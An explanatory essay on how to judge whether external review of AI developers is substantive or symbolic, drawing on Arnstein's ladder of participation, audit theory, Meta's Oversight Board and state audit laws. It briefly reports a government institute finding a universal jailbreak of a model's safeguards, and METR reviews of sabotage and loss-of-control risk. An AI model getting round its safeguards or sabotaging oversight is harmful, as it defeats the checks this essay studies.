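# How to tell whether external review of AI developers is substantive or symbolic

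## What external review is, and what makes it symbolic

In an external review of an AI developer, people who do not work for the company examine its models, safety practices or governing documents. Developers here are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Reviewers might test whether a new model can help someone break into a computer network, or check whether the company keeps its published security promises. They might also comment on its model constitution, which describes the values and behavior the company wants its models to have.

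Users, insurers, investors and policymakers live with the risks of AI systems but know few details of how companies build, test and safeguard them (Brundage et al., 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing*). This is why outsiders ask for external review. Companies also want to release products on time, which gives them a reason to judge their own precautions generously. An outside reviewer could correct for both problems, but much depends on the terms of the review. Developers usually give reviewers access under individually negotiated contracts that the public seldom sees, and they can influence when a review happens, what it covers and whether the findings are published.

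External review grew quickly in 2026. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators that autumn, though questions remained about the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. In early December six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed with the White House that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the pledges are voluntary and that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. A company can meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. Whether the review is substantive or symbolic depends on what the company would do with an alarming report from its auditor.

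### The forms of review

In an audit, in the strict sense, an independent party checks stated claims against agreed criteria and then gives an opinion. People also use the word loosely for almost any outside check. An accountant auditing a company's books compares them with accounting standards and states whether they give a fair picture. An AI auditor might check a developer's promise to restrict access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) against the access logs and security settings, then state whether the developer kept its promise.

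It is harder to judge whether the promise was good enough, because an auditor needs a standard, and standards for advanced AI are still immature. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, asked for public comments on AI accountability and found respondents divided over whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on criteria. In *AI System Evaluations* (2024), the NTIA said that an audit should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations and about the company's governance controls. One respondent, the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a trade-union body, warned that certifications generally show only that a developer followed guidelines that it or its industry wrote. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) prefer external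 audit to internal audit, but argue that it requires credible standards and that industry-led standards lack credibility.

Capability testing doesn't require agreed criteria. An evaluator (an outside organisation that tests models or assesses risk) gives a model a set of tasks and measures how well it does. The tasks might test how long a piece of software work the model can finish unaided, or whether it can guide a novice through a dangerous laboratory procedure. The result is an empirical finding about one model under the conditions of the test. Success proves that the model has the ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it lacks it, because better tools or a cleverer prompt might have drawn the ability out. Neither result shows how well the company guards the model after release.

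A risk assessment combines test results with other evidence to judge how likely serious harm is. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, does both kinds of work. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan to assess each company as a whole instead of one model at a time, using capability tests, real-world impacts, extrapolation and information from the companies. Such an assessment can settle whether the available evidence supports a claim such as "the risk is currently low", but it is still a judgement, and another competent assessor might weigh the same evidence differently.

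Advisory boards and public consultations mostly concern what a company ought to do. A company appoints advisory board members, usually for their expertise, and seeks their advice over months or years. Members can point out considerations that staff missed, but management can decline their advice. A public consultation gathers views from many people, who need no expertise. It suits questions that measurement cannot answer, such as which values a model constitution should contain, but it cannot establish whether the finished model follows that constitution. Both vary widely in how much power they give outsiders, and Sherry Arnstein's ladder of participation is the classic way to rank this.

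Where a statute allows it, government inspectors can demand documents and start penalty proceedings, so they can settle whether a company has broken a rule. Much of what officials do with AI models is instead capability testing with the developers' cooperation, such as the pre-release tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Officials also answer to superiors with interests of their own. PBS News reported in *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (November 2026) that officials at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked by the White House to report informally to one of the White House's offices, and that the request raised concerns about the centre's independence.

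In everyday use, people blur these categories. A CalMatters story, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), describes evaluators as professionals who "audit systems on behalf of the companies that create them". METR is more careful, and its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists model evaluations, its own risk assessments and its reviews of developers' risk assessments separately. It once stated publicly that it had not audited anyone, to dispel the idea that it had official oversight relationships with all the large developers and would speak up if it saw something seriously wrong. Financial auditors call a similar problem the expectations gap. The public takes a clean audit as a guarantee against fraud, although the auditor undertook to do less than that.

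People can still disagree about how to classify METR's work. Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against standards, both with deep access to non-public information. They write that auditing of this kind did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Yet they count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, done after METR's disclaimer, among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where auditors take the most on trust.

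### A counterfactual test

Any of these forms can be substantive or symbolic. A review was substantive if finding a problem would have changed the developer's decision or given outsiders information they could use, such as grounds for a regulator to open a case or a reason for a customer to wait. It was symbolic if the developer's decisions and the public's knowledge would have been the same no matter what the reviewers found.

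Suppose a company plans to release a model on the first of the month and hires an evaluator to find out whether it gives useful help to someone building a biological weapon. The contract bars release until the evaluator reports and allows the evaluator to publish. The evaluator spends three weeks trying hard to get such help from the model and fails, so the company releases it on schedule. The review was substantive even though the plan didn't visibly change, because a different result would have stopped the launch.

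Suppose a second company commissions the same tests, but the evaluator signs a confidentiality clause and delivers the report a week after the launch. This review is symbolic even though the report is scathing, because managers read it and change nothing, while the company truthfully states on its website that outside experts have tested the model.

External review protects against a serious problem only if reviewers find and report it, and the finding then changes a decision or reaches outsiders in a form they can use. The chance that review makes a difference is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability that the second follows. If reviewers have an 80 per cent chance of catching a problem, and their finding has a 10 per cent chance of having any effect, the review makes a difference in 8 out of 100 cases where a problem exists. Review also gives little protection when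 a company would act on every finding but shows reviewers only the harmless parts of its system. On this view, the difference between substantive and symbolic review is one of degree, and symbolic reviews are those with close to zero chance of making a difference.

Nobody can directly observe how a developer would have acted if a review had reached different findings. The closest evidence comes from cases in which reviewers did find a problem. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-release tests by British and American government bodies, which found safety issues that developers then fixed. Those reviews did influence conduct, but fixing a flaw before a launch costs a company much less than cancelling the launch, and we can't tell from these cases what the developers would have done about a flaw they couldn't fix. Influence can also come earlier and be hard to detect, because a company that expects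 a serious examination may strengthen its safeguards beforehand. For most reviews, one has to infer the likely influence from what the contract allows, who receives the report and who can stop a release.

### Why symbolic review needs no bad faith

A review can become symbolic without anyone intending it, though some companies may also commission reviews purely for show. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) observed that an organisation's charts, policies and programmes often have little to do with its daily work. The usual theory was that organisations adopt these formal structures to coordinate work efficiently. Meyer and Rowan proposed that organisations also adopt them to gain legitimacy and resources. Society comes to regard certain structures as marks of a responsible organisation, and adopting them brings these benefits whether or not the work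 improves. They called these beliefs myths because people take the value of the structures for granted without checking results. Safety was one of their examples. Once it becomes a public issue and professions and programmes develop around it, organisations adopt them.

Formal structure can interfere with an organisation's work, because general rules fit particular cases badly and rules from different sources conflict. An organisation that drops the structure loses legitimacy, and one that follows it strictly loses efficiency. Meyer and Rowan describe how organisations avoid this choice by decoupling, which means keeping the structure but letting daily work depart from it. Goals become vague and data on results disappear from view. In their example, hospitals aim to treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore information on cure rates. Decoupling works because everyone assumes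 that everyone else is doing the job properly, which Meyer and Rowan call the logic of confidence and good faith. Inspection threatens that assumption, so organisations minimise it or turn it into a ceremony. Outside bodies such as accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government agencies often accept credentials at face value, since that is more stable and certain than inspecting.

Meyer and Rowan insisted that the resulting confidence is "in no way fraudulent". People who believe in the structure often work hard behind the scenes to make things turn out well. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupling is bad for society overall.

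Their account fits AI developers only in part. They expected decoupling mainly where outsiders find the output hard to appraise. Customers can tell whether a model writes good code, so market pressure limits decoupling there. But they can hardly tell how safe the model is, which leaves more room for decoupling on safety. For example, a safety team that sincerely wants outside scrutiny might invite an evaluator, while a product team with a launch date sets the schedule and a legal department that fears leaks writes the confidentiality clause. The report then arrives too late and reaches nobody who could stop the launch, even though nobody planned a sham review.

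Reviewers have their own reasons to be tactful with the companies they review. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR writes that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this influenced the design of the exercise, including the choice to offer participants a silent exit. When METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, it had to assume for many claims that the company was answering in good faith. METR disclosed both facts itself, but they still limit what its reviews can establish, and an honest reviewer can work under such limits for years.

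Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, examined auditing in a similar way. *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997) argues that audits often reassure people more than they inform them, because auditors tend to check an organisation's systems of control instead of the work itself, and organisations learn to produce the records that auditors want. In a later paper, *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2019), Power grants that theories of legitimacy explain well why organisations adopt practices of doubtful value, but argues that they explain less well how adoption happens and why auditing keeps expanding despite widespread criticism. The paper also holds that auditing does not inherently subvert value and may add to it. A tedious yearly check may still make a company keep logs that an investigator may later need.

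The NTIA credits Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu with coining "audit-washing" in a 2023 article to describe the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system's characteristics, performance or risks. They also wrote *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. More broadly, a company engages in audit-washing when it uses a weak or narrow audit to claim credit for accountability. This can leave outsiders worse off than having no audit, because they may think the question is settled when they would otherwise know that nobody had checked. Audit-washing can be deliberate, but it can also result from decoupling, such as when the staff who announce an audit don't know how little it covered.

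### Five places where a review can fail

Mozilla told the NTIA that people can be more confident an audit is not audit-washing only if the incentives are right and the auditors have enough independence and access. Others have drawn up lists of criteria, including ASPIRE. The five tests below follow from the counterfactual test. Scope, access and independence mainly affect whether reviewers find and report a problem, while authority and publication affect whether the report leads to any change.

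1. A review fails on binding authority when nobody outside the company can make it act on a bad finding.
2. It fails on scope when the company can steer the reviewers away from the questions, systems or period in which the problem lies.
3. It fails on access when the reviewers cannot see the models, records or people they would need in order to find the problem.
4. It fails on independence when the reviewers owe their appointment or income to the company and stand to lose by reporting what they found.
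5. It fails on publication when the company can keep the findings, or the parts that matter, from people who could use them.

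## Arnstein's ladder as a measure of outsiders' power

The best-known scale of how much power outsiders have over someone else's decisions comes from American city planning. In the 1960s three federal programmes (urban renewal, the anti-poverty programme and Model Cities) called on local officials to involve residents in plans for poor neighbourhoods. Sherry Arnstein (1969), in *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, ranked the ways officials did this by how far residents could determine the outcome. She had been chief adviser on citizen participation for Model Cities at the Department of Housing and Urban Development.

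Arnstein equated citizen participation with citizen power, which meant redistributing power so that people excluded from politics and the economy could help decide how officials share information, set goals and spend tax money. Without that redistribution, she argued, participation lets the powerful claim that "all sides were considered" while only some sides benefit. She illustrated this with a 1968 French student poster that conjugates the verb "participate" but replaces the final "they participate" with "they profit."

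### The eight rungs

The ladder has eight rungs in three groups. Arnstein called the bottom two nonparticipation, because their real purpose was to let officials "educate" or "cure" the residents. The next three are degrees of tokenism, where residents can hear, speak and sometimes advise, but officials keep the right to decide. The top three give residents some decision-making power. The table pairs her marker for each rung with an invented example of an AI developer treating outsiders similarly.

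| Rung | What residents have | Invented example at an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation (nonparticipation) | Seats on a rubber-stamp committee that officials use to win support | The company announces a panel of well-known names that never examines a model |
| 2. Therapy (nonparticipation) | Activities meant to correct the residents instead of the problem | The company answers complaints about safety with a course on using AI well |
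| 3. Informing (tokenism) | Facts from officials, often late, with no channel for a reply | The company publishes a safety report after release |
| 4. Consultation (tokenism) | A chance to give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will use them | The company surveys users about its model's values |
| 5. Placation (tokenism) | A few hand-picked seats or a right to advise, while officials judge the advice | The company appoints expert advisers and may decline their advice |
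| 6. Partnership (citizen power) | Shared decisions, under rules that neither side can change alone | The company and an outside body jointly set the conditions for release |
| 7. Delegated power (citizen power) | A majority of seats, or a veto, on a particular plan | An outside body has the final say on releasing one class of model |
| 8. Citizen control (citizen power) | Full charge of policy and management, ideally with direct funding | A public body runs the system itself |

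Arnstein looked at who held the seats, money, staff and vetoes when she placed a programme near the top of her ladder. Philadelphia officials wrote an application of more than 400 pages for Model Cities money, then called a hasty meeting and asked community leaders to endorse it. The leaders threatened a protest, won a couple of weeks to study the application, and replaced its weak advisory role for residents with an agreement to share power. The residents' organisation received five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners and organisers. The local Model Cities agency could not send a plan to the city council until it had settled any disagreement with the residents. Arnstein classed this as partnership, and a residents' corporation in New Haven as having reached delegated power. The corporation received $110,000 of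 the city's $117,000 planning grant and held eleven of the twenty-one seats on the board that would review its plan.

Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of them did so in response to angry demands. None reached citizen control, because city councils kept final approval. This is some reason to doubt that AI companies will hand over power unprompted, though it comes from a single programme in one country.

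Officials could also involve residents in a lot of activity and still control the result. At a meeting in Providence, Rhode Island, residents objected that the city planned four playgrounds for small children in a neighbourhood's white district and only two in its black district. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs. The residents endorsed the plan, though most could not follow the explanation and federal observers could see that fairer options existed. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers most wanted playgrounds, but most of these women also lacked information, because they did not know what else they could ask for. Arnstein suspected that they would have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible.

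Consultation still worked sometimes. Planners in Denver assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to create new credit institutions instead. By the counterfactual test, this consultation was substantive, even though the residents had no veto. People without power can change a decision when those in charge happen to listen, but they can't count on it. A low rung therefore suggests that outsiders' influence is unreliable, but doesn't prove that they had none.

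Arnstein called the ladder a simplification. She wrote that the real world might need 150 rungs with blurrier boundaries, that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc, and that some features could appear on any rung. For example, a city might hire residents for their skills or to keep them quiet.

### AI projects on the ladder

*Power and Public Participation in AI* (Corbett, Denton and Erete, 2023) uses the ladder to compare participatory approaches to AI development in recent scholarship. It finds that most of this work informs or consults participants rather than making them partners or delegating control to them, and that papers are often written in a style that obscures how much power participants had. A phrase like "we worked with the community" could describe almost any rung, so a reader needs to know who could overrule whom.

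*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar result by analysing 80 research papers that described their approach as participatory AI and interviewing 12 of the papers' authors. Most projects consulted people on specific details of implementation and did not let them make the key design decisions. The researchers often wanted to give participants more power but ran short of time and money. Some used other people, or even algorithms, as proxies for the people affected. *The Right to AI* (2025) likewise places users at informing or consultation "at best" under traditional AI practices.

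These studies mostly describe academic projects. The closest evidence on companies comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that takes no money from technology companies. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts between September 2022 and January 2023. Interviewees named consultation most often as their method, generally with subject experts rather than members of the public. They described participation as expensive and said nobody was clearly responsible for it. One practitioner recalled a team being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. Interviewees also saw little reason to publish what they did, partly because competitors might learn from it. Groves and colleagues concluded that the labs' piecemeal approach gave participants no decision-making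 power.

Twelve interviews are a small sample, and AI companies have changed a great deal since January 2023. But most interviewees volunteered because they knew about public participation, so if anything the sample should overstate how much of it the labs did. Even so, most interviewees did not feel equipped to describe their own organisation's work on it.

A method's name also doesn't settle which rung it belongs on, because the same method can come with very different rights. Groves and colleagues sorted the methods that interviewees mentioned and put surveys under nonparticipation, whereas Arnstein treats them as a common form of consultation. More surprisingly, they put audits and impact assessments under citizen power. An audit could belong there if citizens commissioned it and could act on the findings. When a company hires the auditor, sets the terms and decides what to do about the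 report, the audit looks more like placation.

### Public input on the values of models

Two AI companies have asked the public what values their models should have. In October 2023 Anthropic published *Collective Constitutional AI*, an experiment it ran with a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project. About 1,000 American adults helped draft a constitution for a chatbot. They used Polis, an online tool where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers removed duplicate and unsuitable statements, kept those with broad support across groups with differing opinions, and rewrote them as principles for training. About half of the resulting document overlapped with the constitution Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

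Anthropic trained one small model on each version of the constitution and found that the model trained on the public version showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes, with similar scores in language and mathematics. The company didn't adopt the public constitution for Claude, its commercial model, but in 2024 it added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI's exercise concerned its Model Spec, the company's equivalent of a model constitution. *Collective alignment* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts, on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained the rankings. Participants did not review the Spec itself. OpenAI then had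 one of its own models rank the same responses by applying the Spec, and looked for places where the model's rankings differed from the participants'.

Participants agreed with this automated ranking about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were typically about political content, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent is a rough measure of support for the Spec, because the ranking model had to interpret vague rules and was itself trained on human preference data. OpenAI acknowledges both problems.

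Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. OpenAI's internal reviewers then weighed these against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks that the survey could not capture, such as mass political manipulation. The company adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its guidance on political content but declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and put off a decision on erotica for adults. It did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

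Both exercises belong on the consultation rung. The company made the decisions, and participants had no seats on the body that approved the text, no vote on the final version, and no power to block a change or appeal against a refusal. The exercises rank above nonparticipation because the public gave the company information and some of it reached the documents.

Polis users could help set the agenda by adding statements on subjects the organisers had not thought of, while OpenAI chose the prompts in advance. Much like the mothers in the playground surveys, OpenAI's participants ranked the options in front of them without weighing the trade-offs between principles. OpenAI lists this as a limitation. It also published the participants' data, which helps outsiders check the company's reading of the results but gives them no way to correct it.

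OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes investing in such feedback as a way "to help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. A company can learn what people want from a consultation, but people would have control only if they could also make the company comply.

### What would move participation up the ladder

In *Beyond Participatory AI*, Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) explain why a developer's good intentions don't make up for outsiders' lack of power. They borrow from political philosophy the idea that a person is dominated when subject to someone else's arbitrary will, even a kind one. A benevolent dictator's subjects may live well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to. A developer has a milder version of the same power when it invites public comment but can ignore the comments or end the invitation at any time, so participation lacks what Maas and Moreno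 Inglés call "teeth".

Their first remedy is legal. The European Union's AI Act mentions involving outside stakeholders, but phrases like "when relevant" leave the choice to the company. Maas and Moreno Inglés doubt that a statute could specify exactly whom to invite in every case, because a hospital and a court need different people. They suggest that the law should instead require each design process to include an independent party trained in stakeholder inclusion. This party would recommend whom to involve and check that developers took those people's views into account. Developers would have to disclose the input they received and how they used it, and participants could contest the result.

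Their second remedy concerns ownership. A few companies control most of the computing power and other assets needed to build advanced AI, so outsiders have a weak bargaining position regardless of the consultation rules. Maas and Moreno Inglés discuss cooperatives and public ownership at levels from local to global, but concede nobody has a clear roadmap. The legal proposal is more practical, though it too depends on legislators willing to impose it.

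*Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (Mushkani, 2026) addresses a more practical problem: participants often cannot find out what became of their contributions. It proposes a Participation Ledger, a database that links each contribution to the change it led to and to a test that anyone maintaining the system can repeat. Suppose residents notice that an image generator used in planning a park leaves out continuous wheelchair-accessible paths. The ledger would record their complaint, the repair, and prompts for checking it. If a later version failed the check, an authorised community representative could issue a "Capability Voucher" asking for the feature to be paused until the developers fixed it. Contributors whose tests caught a new fault could also earn credits, which an organisation might convert into pay.

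Mushkani compared this standard with public documents from four urban AI projects. Only one stated its terms of pay, and none fully documented the links between what participants contributed and what changed. The projects may have done more than they wrote down. The ledger has had only a basic technical check, so nobody yet knows whether it would give participants more influence in practice.

A ledger would make it harder for a company to falsely claim that it had listened. The vouchers are a weaker safeguard, because they bind only an organisation that has agreed to honour them or is required to by contract. A city that buys planning software could include that requirement in the purchase agreement. Ordinary users of a chatbot have no comparable leverage over its developer, which could adopt vouchers one year and drop them the next.

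### Is a higher rung always better?

Critics of the ladder object to the idea that more citizen control is always better. *Varieties of Participation in Complex Governance* (2006), by the political scientist Archon Fung, argues that consultation suits some decisions better than full citizen control. *The snakes and ladders of user involvement* (2006), by Jonathan Tritter and Alison McCallum, makes a related argument about health care, that focusing only on power neglects the different kinds of knowledge patients and professionals bring and confuses the means of involving people with the end. For example, a patient may want doctors to take a symptom seriously without wanting to manage the hospital.

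There are many similar cases in AI. Members of the public have no special insight into whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so giving them a vote on the answer would not make it more accurate. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich argues that participation is expensive and slow, and can lead to worse-informed decisions. He thinks these drawbacks would be justified if AI created new forms of coercion or had pervasive effects of its own, but that it does neither. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have built it into their work. That is a reason to give affected people some say, though it doesn't tell us which decisions they should make. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept much of the objection about drawbacks, and favour involving representative groups rather than everyone.

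Arnstein acknowledged arguments that community control costs more, fragments public services, conflicts with professional standards, and can leave residents in charge of a programme without enough money to succeed. She replied that residents had tried everything else and it had failed. Her reply is somewhat persuasive where officials have repeatedly ignored people, but less so where consultation hasn't had a fair trial. We can use the ladder to measure power without assuming that the top rung is always best. For example, a developer that calls a survey "democratic governance" has misdescribed it, even if a survey was the sensible choice.

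The other main objection is that a single scale leaves out too much. Fung proposed three dimensions: who takes part, how they communicate and reach decisions, and how much authority they have over the outcome. Delgado and colleagues keep a scale that runs from consultation to ownership, but add four questions: why participation is needed, what is on the table, who is involved, and what form participation takes. Two exercises on the same rung can differ on all four questions. A random sample of citizens might spend several weekends questioning experts before making recommendations, while ten of a company's best customers fill in a form. If the company may ignore both groups, both exercises are consultations, but the first will probably produce better-informed advice and is much harder to dismiss as unrepresentative.

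Model Cities had the same problem. HUD staff found in 1968 that most local agencies were not working with groups that truly represented their neighbourhoods. Those who took part tended to be upwardly mobile workers, so their consent to a plan was weak evidence of what the unemployed, the young or the poorest residents thought of it. Arnstein reported this finding, but her ladder doesn't measure how representative the participants are. A board on which residents hold most of the seats counts as delegated power even if those residents speak for only part of the neighbourhood.

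The ladder's defenders can accept all this and still insist that power matters. *Power to the People?* (2022) describes the ladder as a linear model, but treats power as the key point of Arnstein's critique. Careful selection and good discussion improve advice, but they don't oblige anyone to take it. So it makes sense to use the ladder only to measure authority, and to ask separately who took part, what they could discuss and how much they knew.

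### Representing the public and being independent

Arnstein wrote about people who had a claim to power because officials were making plans for their neighbourhoods. An expert who reviews an AI model has no such claim. Nobody elected the staff of METR, for instance, and they don't speak for the people a dangerous model would harm. Their findings deserve attention if the reviewers are competent and have no stake in the answer.

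Representativeness and independence are easy to confuse, so they need separate checks. Reviewers represent the public when the people affected choose them or can hold them to account, or, more weakly, when they are a sample that resembles the population. They are independent of a company when they have no ties to it that might bias their judgement. Reviewers can have one quality without the other. A panel that resembles the national population is not independent if the company recruits it, briefs it and decides whether to invite it back. A university laboratory with its own funding may be fully independent but represent nobody. In Arnstein's account of placation, the "worthy" residents whom officials picked for city boards often had neither quality.

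The Philadelphia residents' organisation depended on a subcontract from the agency whose plans it reviewed, which an auditor's independence rules would treat as a warning sign. It could still bargain hard because it answered to a federation of neighbourhood groups that might protest. Arnstein thought partnership worked best when residents had an organised base of this kind and could hire and fire their own technicians. An AI evaluator that depends on one developer for income usually has no such base, so its independence needs other protection.

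The roles of representative and evaluator can also conflict. A representative has reason to change position when constituents change their minds, but an evaluator who has measured how well a model can break into a power company's network should report the same result however the public feels about it. On questions of value, such as how a chatbot should discuss politics or religion, technical skill gives an evaluator no special right to decide. A company that asks only experts about its model constitution leaves out the people the answers will affect.

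Much of the ladder still applies to expert review. A reviewer, like a residents' board, can be judged by whether it has a veto, whether the other side can change the rules alone, and whether it has its own staff. Residents in Model Cities complained that they received superficial information and sometimes not even copies of official documents. They also said that when they had to write plans themselves, they had too little time and technical help to produce anything but conventional ones. An evaluator with a week to test a model and no access to internal records is in a similar position.

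The top rung, citizen control, is a poor goal for external review, because reviewers who ran the company would be judging their own decisions and would lose their independence. A better goal is partnership or delegated power over a narrow question, such as whether a company may release a particular model. Some company boards hold binding powers of roughly this kind. But a reviewer with a veto still has no public mandate, and its approval may lend legitimacy to a company whose larger choices nobody outside has agreed to.

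The independent party that Maas and Moreno Inglés propose is one way to combine the two roles. It would have a legal duty to check that developers heard the people affected and dealt with what they said, but it would not claim to speak for them. Much would depend on who appointed it and whether it could do more than object when a developer ignored those people.

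## Whether the company must act on a bad finding

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 publicly in April 2026, relying on safeguards to stop ordinary users from exploiting its considerable hacking abilities. With six hours of expert work, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique for getting around those safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix with its own tests, but the institute could not properly test the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argues that outside testing has limited effect when evaluators cannot verify that a model is safe to release and the company has no obligation to listen to them.

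OpenAI changed the product in response to the review, so the review wasn't symbolic. But the institute had no binding authority, so OpenAI could still have released the model if the institute had found the final safeguards weak too.

### Degrees of authority

A reviewer's power over a company can take several forms between mere advice and a legal order.

| Degree | What the company owes after a bad finding | Who can enforce it | Whether the company can withdraw |
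|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Nobody | At any time |
| Duty to reply in public | A published response, which may be a refusal | Nobody, unless a law or contract creates the duty | At any time, if the duty rests on its own promise |
| Commitment fixed in advance | The step it promised to take after such a finding | Nobody, unless a law or contract backs the promise | Usually, by rewriting its policy |
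| Reviewer's veto | A halt until the reviewer agrees to go ahead | The reviewer, in court if a contract grants the veto | When the contract ends |
| Enforceable order | Obedience, or a penalty | A regulator or court | No, though it can appeal |

Suppose an evaluator finds that an unreleased model would help a novice make a nerve agent. If the evaluator's role is advisory, it can urge the company to delay the release. If the company also has a duty to reply, it must put any refusal in writing, and journalists and customers can then hold it to its reasons. But a sentence or two saying it considered the matter carefully might satisfy that duty.

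A company that commits to a rule before it knows the result has less reason to weaken the rule. For example, its policy might rule out releasing any model that gives novices serious help with chemical weapons. The company usually still decides what counts as serious help. If the reviewer has a veto, the reviewer makes that decision instead. But when the veto is set out in a contract, normally only the parties can sue to enforce it, and a reviewer who hopes for more work may be reluctant to take a client to court.

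A regulator's order doesn't depend on the company's agreement, and the company can't let it lapse. But it requires a legal power that covers the case and officials willing to use it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board can make nearly binding decisions about individual posts, but it can only advise Meta on broader policies. Since 2020 it has reviewed Meta's choices about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Users who have lost an appeal within Meta can take their case to the Board, which selects a small fraction of these cases and rules on whether the post should stay up. Meta has promised to carry out each ruling within seven days unless that would break the law. The Board can also recommend policy changes, which Meta must answer publicly within 60 days but may refuse.

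In 2023 the Board used both powers in one case. Hun Sen, then prime minister of Cambodia, had threatened his political opponents with violence in a Facebook video, which Meta left up. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and recommended suspending Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but declined to suspend the accounts.

In December 2025, the Board calculated that Meta had implemented 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations. That is a high rate for advice that Meta was free to refuse, and some evidence that reviewers can have influence without a veto. But a request to explain a rule more clearly counts as much in that figure as a request to suspend a head of government's account. Board members may also avoid recommending things they expect Meta to reject, and Meta might have made some of the changes anyway. We would learn more from how often Meta accepted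 recommendations that lost it money or political favour.

The Board has had little control over Meta's biggest decisions. In January 2025 Meta announced the end of its American fact-checking programme and relaxed its rules on hateful conduct. Three months later the Board criticised Meta for acting hastily and recommended that the company assess the effects on human rights, but the Board could not reverse the changes. *Embedding Ethical Oversight in AI Governance through Independent Review*, by Drukarch and Viktorova, describes the Board as a potentially scalable model for review but notes that critics object to its limited scope.

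Even the Oversight Board's binding rulings depend on Meta's promise to follow them, since no regulator would step in if Meta ignored one. But Meta has followed them. Open defiance would discredit an institution Meta spent years building, and Meta can't respond to an unwelcome ruling by taking back the Board's money, which is held in a trust. An AI developer could copy this arrangement by letting evaluators require a fix for a particular jailbreak, while treating their opinion on whether to release the model as advice.

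### Advisory bodies that companies overruled or closed

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in late March 2019 and dissolved it in early April, before it had met. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigrants. Drukarch and Viktorova conclude that such a body needs transparent selection of members and a structure that gives it authority. The case supports the first conclusion better than the second, because the council collapsed over its membership before anyone could learn whether Google would have taken its advice. Still, the council existed at Google's invitation, and Google ended it with a short announcement.

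Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that lasted longer. In 2019 the board recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small police trial of Taser-armed drones. Weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced plans to develop such drones for schools. Nine of the twelve board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

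The Axon case supports both sides of the argument about authority. The board's vote didn't stop the announcement, though a veto might have. Yet Axon paused the project after a public outcry. The resignations added to that outcry, but we can't tell how much, because many other people objected at the same time. Members can also carry out a threat to resign only once, and the company then loses its most critical advisers.

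DeepMind Health, the DeepMind division that worked with British hospitals, had a panel of independent reviewers from 2016. The panel had a budget, could commission its own investigations, and published yearly reports. In 2018 it pressed DeepMind to clarify its business model and its relationship with Alphabet, which owned both DeepMind and Google. That November DeepMind announced that the team behind its main hospital app would join Google, and the panel ended. The reorganisation seems to have been a business decision rather than an attempt to silence the reviewers. But the panel could not require review to continue under Google, even though the move bore directly on the concerns it had raised.

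### What follows a bad audit under state law

Illinois, New York and California have all passed laws on the safety of frontier models, the largest and most capable AI systems. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which calls the requirement a significant new obligation.

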